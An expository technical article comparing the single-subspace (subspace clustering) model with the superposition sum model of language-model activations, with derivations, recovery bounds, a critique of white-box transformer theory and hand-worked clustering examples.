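# One subspace per data point or a sum of many: two models of neural network activations

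## The two models and the words needed to compare them

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often treat a network's activations, the values it computes, as points in a high-dimensional space and look for simple geometry among them. Subspace clustering, a family of methods from computer vision and statistics, assumes that each point lies in one of several low-dimensional subspaces. The superposition picture of language models assumes that each point is a sum of vectors from many subspaces. The two assumptions use much of the same mathematics but lead to different descriptions of the same data.

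A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, usually hundreds or thousands. In the sentence "The council will vote on Tuesday," the network uses the activation at "Tuesday" to predict what comes next. That prediction depends on the day of the week, the language and topic of the text, and the token's position and grammatical role. A single cluster label could represent one of these properties, but it could represent all of them only if every combination had its own cluster.

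### The models in symbols

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart that passes through the origin. In the single-subspace model an activation x has the form

x = Uₖa + ε, for a single k between 1 and K.

The columns of Uₖ are a basis of subspace k, the vector a holds the point's coordinates in that subspace, and ε is noise. Apart from the noise, the data lie in a union of subspaces, the set of all points that are in at least one of the K subspaces. A common variant shifts each subspace away from the origin by a fixed vector, which makes it an affine subspace.

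In the sum model the activation has the form

x = Σ Vᵢzᵢ + ε, with the sum running over all i in a set S.

Each Vᵢ is a basis of one low-dimensional subspace, here called a group, which holds one feature, such as the day of the week. The vector zᵢ gives the value of that feature. The active set S is the set of groups that make a nonzero contribution to this activation, and s is the number of groups in it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the model for language models in nearly this form and add two conditions. The active set is always far smaller than the total number of groups, and the groups are close to orthogonal, meaning that the cosine between unit vectors from two different groups never exceeds a small number μ, the coherence. To recover the active set, they also assume s < ½(1 + 1/μ), which allows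 at most five active groups when μ is 0.1.

The single-subspace model requires a method to infer one number, k, for each point, while the sum model requires it to infer which subset of the groups is active at each point, as well as the groups themselves. The models coincide when every active set has exactly one member. Even when active sets are larger, sum-model data lie in a union of subspaces, because all the sums from one fixed active set fill a subspace. The union has one subspace for each active set that occurs, and there can be a great many of these.

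### A small example

Three dimensions are enough to see the difference. Let the horizontal plane be a group for the weekday, with the seven days spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and let the vertical axis be a group for political content. The circle is not a fanciful choice: Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found weekdays in circular order inside real language models. With Monday at (1, 0, 0), four tokens might have these activations:

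| Token | Active set | s | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" in a recipe | weekday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78, 0) |
| "budget" in a council report | politics | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| "Tuesday" in a council report | weekday, politics | 2 | (0.62, 0.78, 1) |
| "spoon" in a recipe | none | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

"Tuesday" in the recipe lies in the plane and "budget" lies on the axis, so the single-subspace model fits both. "Tuesday" in the council report lies in neither. It is at distance 1 from both, so a rule that assigns each point to the nearest subspace gives a tie. If the political content were a little stronger, with a height of 1.2, the rule would assign the point to the axis; at 0.8 it would assign it to the plane. The weekday is the same in all three cases, but the label would show only which contribution was longer and leave out the other.

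### How sparse subspace clustering assigns one label to each point

Subspace clustering was developed on problems that the single-subspace model fits well. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) point out in *Sparse Subspace Clustering* that images of one person's face under changing light lie near a low-dimensional subspace, as do the tracks of points on one rigid object moving through a video. Each image shows one person and each tracked point is on one object, so one label per data point is enough. *Stochastic Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2020) likewise describes each subspace as corresponding to a class or category.

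Ordinary clustering algorithms such as k-means group points around a common centre. That fails here because two points in the same plane can be far apart. Elhamifar and Vidal's method, sparse subspace clustering, instead uses linear relations among the points to group them, in three steps.

The method first writes each data point as a combination of the others, a step called self-expression. If the columns of the matrix Y are the N data points, then yᵢ = Ycᵢ, with the coefficient cᵢᵢ set to zero so that no point is used to represent itself. This equation usually has infinitely many solutions. The useful ones are sparse, meaning that most coefficients are zero, because a point in a d-dimensional subspace can be written using only d other points from that subspace, in general position, while a combination that includes outside points will generally use more. Finding the sparsest solution is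 computationally intractable in general, so the method minimises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, ‖cᵢ‖₁, which is a convex problem and tends to give sparse answers. Elhamifar and Vidal illustrate this with three subspaces in three dimensions and ten points in each. For a point in one of the subspaces, the solution uses just two other points, both from the same subspace.

The next step is to build a graph whose nodes are the data points. The edge between points i and j has weight |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|, so the weight matrix is W = |C| + |C|ᵀ, where C is the matrix of coefficients. Adding the two terms makes the graph symmetric even when the combination for point i includes point j but not the reverse. If every point is written as a combination of points from its own subspace only, no edge connects points in different subspaces.

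Spectral clustering then cuts the graph into pieces. It takes the normalised Laplacian, a matrix derived from the graph, computes as many of its eigenvectors as there are clusters, and uses their entries as new coordinates for the data points. Points in the same well-connected piece of the graph end up close together in these coordinates, and k-means separates the pieces. The procedure tolerates some wrong edges as long as they are weak. Because k-means outputs a partition, a point with strong edges to two pieces still receives only one label.

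Elhamifar and Vidal extend the method to noisy data by allowing an error term in the self-expression. For affine subspaces, they require the coefficients to sum to one. They show why this matters with two parallel lines in the plane, x = −1 and x = +1. The smallest linear subspace containing either line is the whole plane, so a method that ignores the offsets and uses these subspaces instead cannot tell the lines apart.

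*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to language models, using a mixture of factor analysers to model their activations. An activation from a given component equals that component's centre, plus a vector from its low-dimensional subspace, plus noise. This is the affine single-subspace model with probabilities added. Shafran and colleagues fitted as many as 32,000 components, each with ten dimensions. For every activation, the model gives the probability that it came from each component, and these probabilities sum to one. Even when two components each have a probability of one half, only one of them produced the activation under the model's assumptions.

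### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The recent version of the sum model comes from work on how networks could store many features in few dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction Wᵢ and the features present in an input, with strengths xᵢ, add up to Σ xᵢWᵢ. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the use of these almost orthogonal directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions.

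Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with each other. When one is active, a measurement along the direction of another gives a small false reading. The small example above shows why keeping this interference low requires many dimensions. The weekday plane and the politics axis already use up all three, so any further direction, say for French text, must have a cosine of at least about 0.71 with either the axis or some direction in the plane. A French recipe would then look somewhat political, or somewhat like a particular weekday. In a thousand dimensions the overlap can be far smaller, and features that are rarely active seldom disturb each other.

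Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in very small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published four years later, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

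Engels and colleagues stated two versions of that hypothesis. In the one-dimensional version, which they paraphrase from Elhage and colleagues, a hidden state (their term for an activation) is the sum of sparse one-dimensional features, which far outnumber the dimensions. Each feature has its own vector, and the vectors are pairwise δ-orthogonal, meaning that the cosine between any two is at most δ in absolute value. The multi-dimensional version replaces the vectors with matrices and makes the hidden state "the sum of many (≫ d) sparse low-dimensional irreducible features". This version is the sum model defined above, with δ in place of μ and without the noise term or the explicit limit on s.

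Without the word "irreducible", the hypothesis would be trivial, because any two features could count as one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and their example of parts that never occur together is a dog's breed, with one coordinate for each breed. Days of the week on a circle cannot be split in either way, because every day has a position in the plane and, however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

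The multi-dimensional version is the stricter of the two, because anyone can split a plane into two perpendicular directions and get one-dimensional features again. Engels and colleagues call their evidence for it preliminary and leave open whether it best describes what models do.

The usual tool for recovering such sums is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers, a(h) = σ(Eᵀh), where E is a learned matrix and σ a simple nonlinear function. Its decoder multiplies each number aⱼ by a fixed unit vector dⱼ and adds the results, ĥ = Σ aⱼdⱼ. In the standard form, training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty λ‖a(h)‖₁, which pushes most of the numbers to zero. The nonzero entries, called active latents, serve as the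 active set.

Sparse subspace clustering uses the same kind of penalty for a different purpose. Its dictionary is the data points themselves, and its coefficients only help to build a graph. In an SAE, the coefficients describe the activation, and several can be nonzero at once. An SAE is therefore a restricted form of the sum model. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that giving each latent a single direction amounts to assuming that every group is one-dimensional. A plane that represents the days of the week needs at least two latents, and training may spread it over many more.

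How much features overlap also depends on the measure. The coherence μ is the largest overlap between any two groups, so a single pair can make it large. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, instead takes each feature direction's largest cosine with any other and averages these values over all features.

### One cause or several: the same contrast in statistics

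Statisticians and machine learning researchers drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to language models. Saund (1995), in *A Multiple Cause Mixture Model for Unsupervised Learning*, divides methods into single-cause and multiple-cause models. A single-cause model explains each data point by one hidden event. Saund counts both K-means and the ordinary mixture model as single-cause. A mixture model gives each point a degree of membership in every cluster, but the degrees must sum to one, so more membership in one cluster means less in the others. In a multiple-cause model, several hidden causes can be fully active at once, and each may account for only part of the data point. Saund's example is a grid of 8 × 8 pixels on which any of eight horizontal and eight vertical lines may appear. A multiple-cause model can describe every such image with sixteen causes, one per line, whereas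 a single-cause model would need a cluster for each of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of lines.

The closest ancestor of the sum model in this literature is the cooperative vector quantizer. Ghahramani derived a learning procedure for it in *Factorial Learning and the EM Algorithm* (1995). The model combines several mixtures. Each mixture i selects exactly one of its k options, which the vector sᵢ records, and the expected data point is the sum Σ Wᵢsᵢ. "Factorial" means that separate choices jointly produce the observation. In one test, Ghahramani used 6 × 6 pixel images that each contained a cross, a diagonal line and an empty square. Each shape could appear in 16 locations, so 48 options produced 4,096 different images. After training on 300 of them, each of the model's three mixtures mostly represented a different shape.

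Inference is harder in a factorial model than in a mixture, where one can score each cluster separately. In a factorial model, the best choice for one factor depends on what the others already explain, so an exact calculation has to cover every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ghahramani therefore used approximations.

In the sum model of activations, a group contributes a continuous vector, while a factor in the cooperative vector quantizer contributes one option from a fixed list. Most groups also contribute nothing to a given activation, whereas every factor in the quantizer always contributes an option. The sum model further assumes that contributions add, which does not follow from having multiple causes. They do not add in Saund's images, where a pixel at the crossing of two lines is no blacker than any other pixel on a line.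 Saund argued against plain addition for some kinds of data because correct predictions from some causes can cancel the errors of others, so training does not push the model towards the real parts. Evidence that an activation reflects several features at once therefore counts against the single-subspace model, but does not by itself show that the features add.

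## Mathematical results: when a sum of subspaces is also a union of subspaces

Formally, the single-subspace model also fits data from the sum model, if each active set gets its own subspace. But there are usually far more possible active sets than data points, and clusters correspond to groups only under special conditions.

### From sums to a union

The result comes from signal processing. In *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, Eldar and Mishali (2008) studied how to reconstruct a signal from a limited number of measurements when the signal is a sum of vectors from a few subspaces. The candidate subspaces are known, but the ones that contribute to the signal are not. Their description of the signals applies directly to activations.

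Suppose there are F groups, at most s of which are active at once. Ignoring noise, let W(S) be the set of all sums Σ Vᵢzᵢ over the groups in an active set S, where the coordinates zᵢ can take any values. Adding two such sums, or multiplying one by a number, gives another sum over the same groups, so W(S) is a subspace. Its dimension is at most the total of the dimensions of the groups in S, with equality when the groups are linearly independent. Every activation lies in the W(S) of its active set, and the model allows every point in each W(S), so the set of possible activations is the union of all the W(S). Active sets with fewer than s groups add no points to this union, because leaving a group out is the same as setting its coordinates to zero. The union therefore needs only one subspace for each of the C(F, s) ways to choose s groups from F.

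Eldar and Mishali also write this union algebraically. They place the bases side by side in one wide matrix V = [V₁ … V_F] and stack the coordinates in one long vector z, so that x = Vz. The vector z has F blocks, one per group, and is called block s-sparse because at most s of them are nonzero. Finding which of the C(F, s) subspaces contains x is equivalent to finding the nonzero blocks of z. If every group is a line, each block has a single entry, and block sparsity becomes the ordinary sparsity used in sparse autoencoders.

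The single-subspace model is the case with exactly one nonzero block. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) presents it this way. It then allows any small number of nonzero coefficients, and notes that the result is still a mixture of subspaces, with "a very large value of K" and correlations between the subspaces. The correlations can be strong. If every group has six dimensions and two active sets share 19 of their 20 groups, their 120-dimensional subspaces overlap in at least 114 dimensions.

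The result also has a probabilistic version. Suppose the coordinates in each group are Gaussian and the active set varies at random from token to token. Given its active set, an activation is Gaussian on W(S), so the distribution over all tokens is a mixture with one Gaussian component for each active set. The active set must vary because, as Buchanan and colleagues warn, a sum of independent Gaussian vectors with fixed weights is also Gaussian. If the same groups contributed to every token, the distribution would have only one component, and there would be no separate clusters to find.

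### How many subspaces there are

Suppose again that the space has three dimensions, and that there are eight features, no three of whose directions lie in one plane. If one feature is active at a time, the possible activations form eight lines. With two active features, they form 28 planes. Most points lie on none of these planes, but a random point is usually within a few degrees of one, so a little noise would hide the structure. With three active features, each of the 56 possible sets of directions spans the whole space. Every point then belongs to the union, so membership provides no information about the data.

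The union can restrict the data only if the active groups together have fewer dimensions than the space. In language models they can easily meet this requirement, but the number of subspaces grows very quickly. For a realistic scale, take 4,096 groups of six dimensions each:

| Active groups per token (s) | Possible active sets | Dimension of each subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 6 |
| 2 | 8,386,560 | 12 |
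| 3 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 18 |
| 20 | about 7 × 10⁵³ | up to 120 |

There are more active sets of size three than tokens in a training set of 300 million. At s = 20, each subspace has 120 dimensions and takes at least 120 points to determine, so 300 million tokens could determine at most 2.5 million of them. Some features often occur together and others never do, so far fewer than the 7 × 10⁵³ possible active sets will occur. But the number of sets would have to be smaller than 7 × 10⁵³ by a factor of more than 10⁴⁷ before a clustering method could learn one subspace for each.

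The sum model avoids this by reusing the same groups across many tokens. It has 4,096 × 6 = 24,576 basis vectors to learn, and each token carries information about 20 groups. On average, each group is active in about 1.5 million of the 300 million tokens.

Unlike the subspaces in the example with three active features, these 7 × 10⁵³ subspaces do not come close to filling the space. Each has only 120 dimensions, while the space has 768, the size of an activation in the smallest GPT-2 model. Adding up the probabilities for all the subspaces shows that a vector in a random direction has less than one chance in a thousand of having at least 55% of its squared length in any of them. The sum model with s = 20 therefore restricts activations, even though it has too many subspaces to list.

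### When clusters and groups coincide

A useful cluster label would identify a group. Three conditions make the subspaces of the union correspond exactly to groups or to simple modifications of them, and a fourth makes them correspond approximately.

If only one group is active at a time, W(S) is that group and C(F, 1) = F. Elhamifar and Vidal designed sparse subspace clustering for this case.

The clusters can also follow groups when several are active, provided that all but one of them stay constant. Suppose group i varies from token to token while the others always add up to the same vector c. Then x = Vᵢzᵢ + c, and the activations lie in an affine subspace parallel to group i. The vector c may have a part that lies along the group. With an orthonormal basis, the equation becomes

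x = Vᵢ(zᵢ + Vᵢᵀc) + (c − VᵢVᵢᵀc),

where the first term lies in the group and the second is perpendicular to it. The part of c along the group moves every value of the feature by the same amount. A circle of weekdays thus remains a circle, with its centre in a different place. This is why an analyst who collects only weekday tokens from similar texts may see a clean circle even if many other groups are active. Whether real tokens meet the condition is an empirical question.

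In the small example with the weekday plane and the politics axis, suppose that all weekday tokens from recipes have height 0 and all those from council reports have height 1. An affine method can separate the two sets perfectly, as two parallel planes. Both planes run along the weekday group, so the cluster label records only the political content, which is constant within each cluster, while the position inside the cluster gives the weekday. If political content took many values instead of two, there would be a plane at every height, and the planes would fill the space.

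Groups that always occur together can be treated as one. Suppose the groups are divided into bundles, where all the groups in a bundle are active together and each token has at most one active bundle. The active sets are then disjoint, so the subspace for each set can be treated as one larger group, with s = 1. This fails if the active sets overlap. For example, if the weekday group is active alone in recipes and together with politics in council reports, the subspace for recipes lies inside the subspace for council reports, and "Tuesday" in a recipe fits both. Even when the sets are disjoint, if the members of a bundle vary independently, the merged group is reducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues, so the cluster fits the data but does not isolate a single feature.

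The approximate case is one in which a single group contributes far more than the rest. Let u be the contribution of group i to an activation, let r be the sum of all the other contributions, and consider the rule that assigns x to the nearest group. The distance from x = u + r to group i is at most ‖r‖. Because no vector in another group has a cosine above μ with u, the distance from u to any other group is at least √(1 − μ²)‖u‖. Adding r changes this distance by at most ‖r‖. Group i is therefore the nearest whenever

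‖r‖ < ½√(1 − μ²)‖u‖.

For μ = 0.1, the other contributions together must be less than about half as long as the main one. Different groups must also dominate on different tokens, or all the tokens end up in one cluster.

Even a correct label of this kind may describe the activation badly. If the groups are exactly orthogonal, the nearest one is always the group with the longest contribution, however much the others add. With 20 orthogonal contributions of nearly equal length, the labelled group's contribution makes up only about 5% of the activation's squared length. To make up 90%, it would have to be about 13 times as long as each of the other 19, assuming those are equal in length.

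### Finding the active set when the groups are known

Outside these cases a method has to find several groups for each activation. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, give a condition under which efficient algorithms can do this, assuming that the groups are already known and there is no noise. One of the algorithms, block orthogonal matching pursuit, works as follows when each group has an orthonormal basis:

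1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part not yet explained.
2. Project the residual onto every group and select the group with the longest projection.
3. Fit the coordinates of all the selected groups together by least squares, subtract the result from the activation to get a new residual, and return to step 2.

The group with the longest projection is also the nearest, so assigning an activation to its nearest subspace is the same as running this algorithm and stopping after the first selection.

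The condition has a short explanation. Suppose the longest of the s contributions has length a. The projection of x onto that group has length at least a − (s − 1)μa, because each of the other contributions can cancel at most μa of it. The projection onto an inactive group has length at most sμa. The first selection is therefore an active group if 1 − (s − 1)μ > sμ, which rearranges to

s < ½(1 + 1/μ).

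The residual after each step is again a sum of vectors from the active groups, and its projection onto the groups already selected is zero. The same argument applies to the next selection, so the algorithm finds all the active groups in at most s steps.

Eldar and colleagues state the condition in terms of block-coherence, which is the largest singular value of VᵢᵀVⱼ over all pairs of different groups, divided by the number of dimensions d in each group. With orthonormal bases, that singular value is the largest cosine between the two groups, so block-coherence equals μ/d, and their condition sd < ½(d/μ + d) reduces to the one above. They prove that the condition also guarantees recovery by a convex program that minimises the sum of the block lengths ‖zᵢ‖ among all solutions of Vz = x. Dalili and Mahdavi use the same bound for language models.

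Knowing the blocks helps. Twenty active groups of six dimensions have up to 120 nonzero coefficients. For a method that ignored the blocks, the corresponding condition for ordinary sparsity would give a guarantee only if the largest cosine between individual basis vectors were below 1/239. With the blocks, the cosine between groups needs to be below 1/39, or about 0.026.

Even this is a severe requirement. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√768, or 0.036, and μ depends on the worst pair. Among 4,096 random directions the largest cosine is about 0.19. Nor would a better arrangement solve the problem. The squared cosines among Fd unit vectors in n dimensions must add up to at least (Fd)²/n, and it follows that

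μ² ≥ (Fd − n)/(n(F − 1)).

No arrangement of 4,096 six-dimensional groups in a 768-dimensional space can have μ below 0.087, so the guarantee can cover at most six active groups.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery can still succeed with more than six groups. Its proof allows for the worst case, in which all the small overlaps add up, whereas in a typical activation many of them cancel. A much weaker condition guarantees that the active groups and their coordinates are unique. Eldar and colleagues state that they are unique exactly when no combination of vectors from 2s groups adds up to zero unless all its coefficients are zero. Random six-dimensional groups in a 768-dimensional space satisfy this up to s = 64, although finding the unique solution may then require an impractically long search.

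Eldar and Mishali prove a recovery result that does not rely on the worst pair. It requires the matrix V to approximately preserve the lengths of block-sparse vectors, which suitable random matrices do with high probability. The result also bounds the error when there is noise or the data do not quite fit the model. But in a language model the groups are unknown, and none of these results gives a way to learn them from activations.

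### The token model of white-box transformers

Research on white-box transformers appears to bring the two models together. These networks are designed so that each layer carries out a step of a known procedure for optimising an explicit objective. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues introduced the best-known example, CRATE, in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). They argue that a network should move its tokens towards a mixture of low-dimensional Gaussians supported on incoherent subspaces. Such a mixture is the single-subspace model with Gaussian coordinates.

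In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a mixture of this kind as an idealised model of the activations in trained language models, and write that it "aligns well" with the superposition hypothesis. If this were true in general, one label per token would be enough even under superposition.

Wang and colleagues cite work, including that of Engels and colleagues, that describes activations as sums of sparse features, and conclude that activations lie in a union of possibly many subspaces. This follows from Eldar and Mishali's result if the subspaces are those of active sets. But Wang and colleagues then describe the subspaces as encoding distinct semantic meanings, which fits individual groups better than combinations of groups.

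The exact model is as follows. The tokens are divided into K clusters, and a token i in cluster k has the activation

xᵢ = Uₖaᵢ + Σ Uⱼeᵢⱼ, with the sum running over all j other than k.

The coordinates aᵢ and eᵢⱼ are independent Gaussians, with variance 1 for aᵢ and a smaller variance σ² for eᵢⱼ. Every subspace contributes, as in a sum model, but Wang and colleagues label the first term "signal" and the whole of the second term "noise". Under this labelling, either the weekday or the political content in the activation of "Tuesday" in a council report would count as noise.

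Their main theorem shows that the ratio of signal to this noise grows by the same factor at every layer. Each layer projects the tokens onto every subspace and compares them there. Softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and it gives a large weight to a token's comparison with itself if the token's component in that subspace is large. In the theorem, a threshold above one half then sets smaller weights to zero. For a token in cluster k, the layer therefore increases the component in subspace k by a fixed proportion and leaves the other components unchanged. If the ratio grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, the noise becomes about 58 times smaller relative to the signal over ten layers.

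The proof requires the noise in each subspace to be small. If σ were 1, all K components would be equally large. A token's comparison with itself would pass the threshold in every subspace, and the same layer would increase every component in proportion, leaving the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. Nothing in the activation would distinguish the signal from the other components. The theorem therefore does not cover activations with several contributions of similar size.

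Yu and colleagues use a simpler model to explain attention in CRATE. In this model, a token is a point from one subspace plus Gaussian noise in all directions, with standard deviation σ. The denoising step projects the token onto each subspace and multiplies each projection by a softmax weight that depends on ‖Uₖᵀx‖²/(2σ²). For "Tuesday" in the council report, with political content of height 1.2 and σ = 0.2, this step keeps almost all of the political content and reduces the weekday contribution to about 0.4% of its length. If the political content has height 0.8 instead, the step keeps almost all of the weekday contribution and reduces the political content to about 1% of its length. Yu and colleagues call this model largely idealised, and derive CRATE's actual attention layer from an objective for whole sets of tokens.

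The claim of alignment holds in some of the cases above. If s = 1, the two models are the same. If each column of Uₖ counts as a separate feature, a token is a combination of a few features out of many, as Wang and colleagues say. But the features in one subspace are always available together and never mix with those of another, as when groups occur in disjoint bundles. The claim also holds approximately when one group dominates and the other contributions can be ignored. Whether they can be ignored depends on what the network uses as well as on their size, because a small contribution may still matter for predicting the next word.

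The general claim still fails if each of the K subspaces is read as the subspace of an active set. The theorem assumes that the subspaces are mutually orthogonal, but two active sets that share a group have subspaces that share that group's directions. Only disjoint active sets can satisfy the assumption, and a 768-dimensional space can contain at most six mutually orthogonal 120-dimensional subspaces.

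Orthogonality is a problem even when each subspace is a group. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) points out that feature directions cannot all be orthogonal when there are more features than dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 128 orthogonal groups of six dimensions each, but the example above has 4,096 groups.

Wang and colleagues reply that the assumption is not restrictive, because random low-dimensional subspaces are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, and that the analysis extends to other subspaces. They are right that any two random subspaces are nearly orthogonal. A vector in one of 4,096 random subspaces has on average only 0.8% of its squared length along any other, but the squared lengths of its projections onto all the others add up to about 32 times its own. Extending the analysis to superposition would require controlling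 this combined interference, which does not occur when the subspaces are orthogonal.

CRATE's second step is closer to the sum model. After attention compresses the tokens, the network represents each one as a sparse combination of directions from a learned dictionary, and several directions can be active at once. But in the version Buchanan and colleagues describe, the dictionary has only as many directions as the space has dimensions, so this step does not involve superposition either. Their textbook repeats the signal-and-noise model of tokens for the attention-only network.

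The experiments with the attention-only network do not settle which model real activations follow. Wang and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio on artificial tokens drawn from their own model, and on real text they measured how well the networks predict words. On LAMBADA, a standard test of predicting the last word of a passage, a network with 182 million parameters and the form of attention closest to the theorem was correct 29% of the time. A version with ordinary attention and 122 million parameters reached 38%, and GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached 40%. Training can adjust the subspaces in these networks freely, and each layer adds the outputs of all its attention heads, so a network could score well even if its activations combine many groups.

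## Constructed data: what k-means and sparse subspace clustering return on sums

Language models have far too many possible active sets for each to get its own cluster. A clustering algorithm run on the activations will still return clusters, and two small constructed examples, calculated by hand, show what those clusters can mean. The data contain no noise and the groups are exactly orthogonal, so interference between features does not cause any of the errors.

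### First constructed example: a weekday, a month and a time of day in every point

Let every point be a sum of three vectors,

x = w + m + t.

The vector w represents one of seven weekdays, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 3. The vector m represents one of twelve months on a circle of radius 2, and t represents a time of day, anywhere on a circle of radius 1. The three circles lie in mutually orthogonal planes, and all combinations are equally common.

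The squared distance between two points is then the sum of the squared distances within the three planes:

‖x − x′‖² = ‖w − w′‖² + ‖m − m′‖² + ‖t − t′‖².

The cross terms are zero because they are inner products between vectors from orthogonal planes. At the same time of day, the squared distance between a Tuesday in January and a Wednesday in January is about 6.8, while the squared distance between a Tuesday in January and a Tuesday in July is 16.

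k-means starts with K centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In doing so it lowers the average squared distance from the points to their centres, which is the variance that the clusters leave unexplained. Variances add across the planes just as squared distances do, so the total variance is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Different partitions leave different amounts of it unexplained:

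| Partition | Clusters | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| all points together | 1 | 14 |
| by weekday | 7 | 5 |
| by weekday, but with two neighbouring days merged and then split into half-years | 7 | 5.01 |
| by month | 12 | 10 |
| four sets of neighbouring weekdays, each split into three seasons | 12 | 3.65 |
| by weekday and month | 84 | 1 |
| by weekday, pair of months and half of the day | 84 | 0.86 |

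With seven clusters, partitioning by weekday puts every point at a squared distance of exactly 5 from its own centre and at least 11.8 from any other, so k-means stops if it reaches this partition. The labels contain no information about the month or the time of day, so an analyst who looked only at them would conclude that the data represent weekdays and would miss the other two features.

Clustering by weekday explains the most variance only because the weekday circle is the largest. If the weekday circle had radius 2 and the month circle radius 3, twelve clusters by month would leave a variance of 5 unexplained, compared with 10 for seven clusters by weekday.

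In a finite sample, k-means might not return even the weekdays. Merging two neighbouring days and using the spare centre to split the merged group into half-years raises the unexplained variance only from 5 to 5.01, so chance could make this mixed partition the better fit.

Setting K to the number of months is not enough to recover the months either. K-means can also stop at the partition by month, because each point has a squared distance of 10 from its own month's centre and about 11.1 from the nearest other centre. But analysts usually run k-means from several starting positions and keep the result with the least unexplained variance. They would therefore discard the partition by month in favour of something like the one that combines each of four sets of weekdays with each of three seasons. No cluster in that partition corresponds to a month, and most contain two weekdays.

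A partition needs 7 × 12 = 84 clusters to separate both the weekday and the month. With 84 clusters, k-means can reach a lower squared error by merging neighbouring months and splitting the day in half instead. A sum model with one vector for each weekday and each month, such as Ghahramani's cooperative vector quantizer, needs 7 + 12 = 19 vectors to leave the same variance of 1 as the 84 weekday-month clusters.

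All three groups are active in every point of these data, so there is only one active set, and all the points lie in a single six-dimensional subspace. The correct output of sparse subspace clustering is therefore one cluster. If the user asks for seven clusters, spectral clustering will still cut the graph into seven pieces, but those pieces cannot correspond to different subspaces.

Affine subspaces have the opposite problem, because several partitions fit perfectly. Points with a given weekday vary in month and time of day, so they lie in a four-dimensional affine subspace. Seven such subspaces fit the data, as do twelve four-dimensional ones, one per month, and 84 two-dimensional ones, one per combination of weekday and month. A mixture of factor analysers like the one Shafran and colleagues fitted to language models could use the seven weekday subspaces. This would preserve the month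 as a position within each cluster, but the model would have to learn the same plane of months seven times.

### Second constructed example: two of four planes active in each point

In the second data set, the active set varies from point to point. The data set uses four mutually orthogonal planes, A, B, C and D, in eight dimensions. Each point is the sum of two vectors, each from a different plane. The vectors have random directions and equal lengths, scaled so that the point has length 1.

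Each of the six possible pairs, {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}, fills a four-dimensional subspace. If sparse subspace clustering succeeds, it returns six clusters, one for each pair, and none of them is one of the four planes that generated the data. *Subspace Recovery from Structured Union of Subspaces* (Wimalajeewa, Eldar and Varshney, 2013) studies unions of this kind, with C(F, s) subspaces, in the easier case where the planes are known. Here the planes are unknown, so an analyst would have to work backwards from the six clusters, for example by noticing that the subspaces of {A, B} and {A, C} intersect in plane A. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) suggests treating such a shared part as a concept of its own, although it assumes that concepts normally do not overlap.

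The overlaps also make the six clusters hard to find. *Beyond Linear Subspace Clustering* (2021), a comparison of clustering methods, distinguishes three arrangements of subspaces. Subspaces are independent if the dimension of their sum equals the total of their dimensions, disjoint if every two of them meet only at the origin, and intersecting if some pair shares more than the origin. Independent subspaces are the easiest to separate. The six subspaces here are not independent, because their dimensions add up to 24 in a space of eight. They are not disjoint either, because 12 of the 15 pairs share a plane. The recovery theorems of Elhamifar and Vidal cover only independent and disjoint subspaces.

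Shared planes produce wrong links in the graph. Take unit vectors a in A, b in B and c in C. Then

(a + b)/√2 = (a + c)/√2 + (b − c)/√2.

The point on the left has active set {A, B}, and the points on the right have active sets {A, C} and {B, C}, whose contributions from C cancel. Self-expression can therefore write a point in {A, B} using two points from other active sets, whereas it generally needs four from {A, B} itself, so even the sparsest solution gives wrong links. Exact cancellations are rare when the vectors vary continuously, but not when a feature takes a few fixed values that include opposites, as the twelve months do.

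Sparse subspace clustering minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients rather than their number. This sum is 2 for the wrong link above, and no combination using only points from other active sets has a smaller sum. The target's components in A and B each have length 1/√2, for a total of √2. For a point from any other active set, the corresponding total is at most 1/√2, so the absolute coefficients must add up to at least 2.

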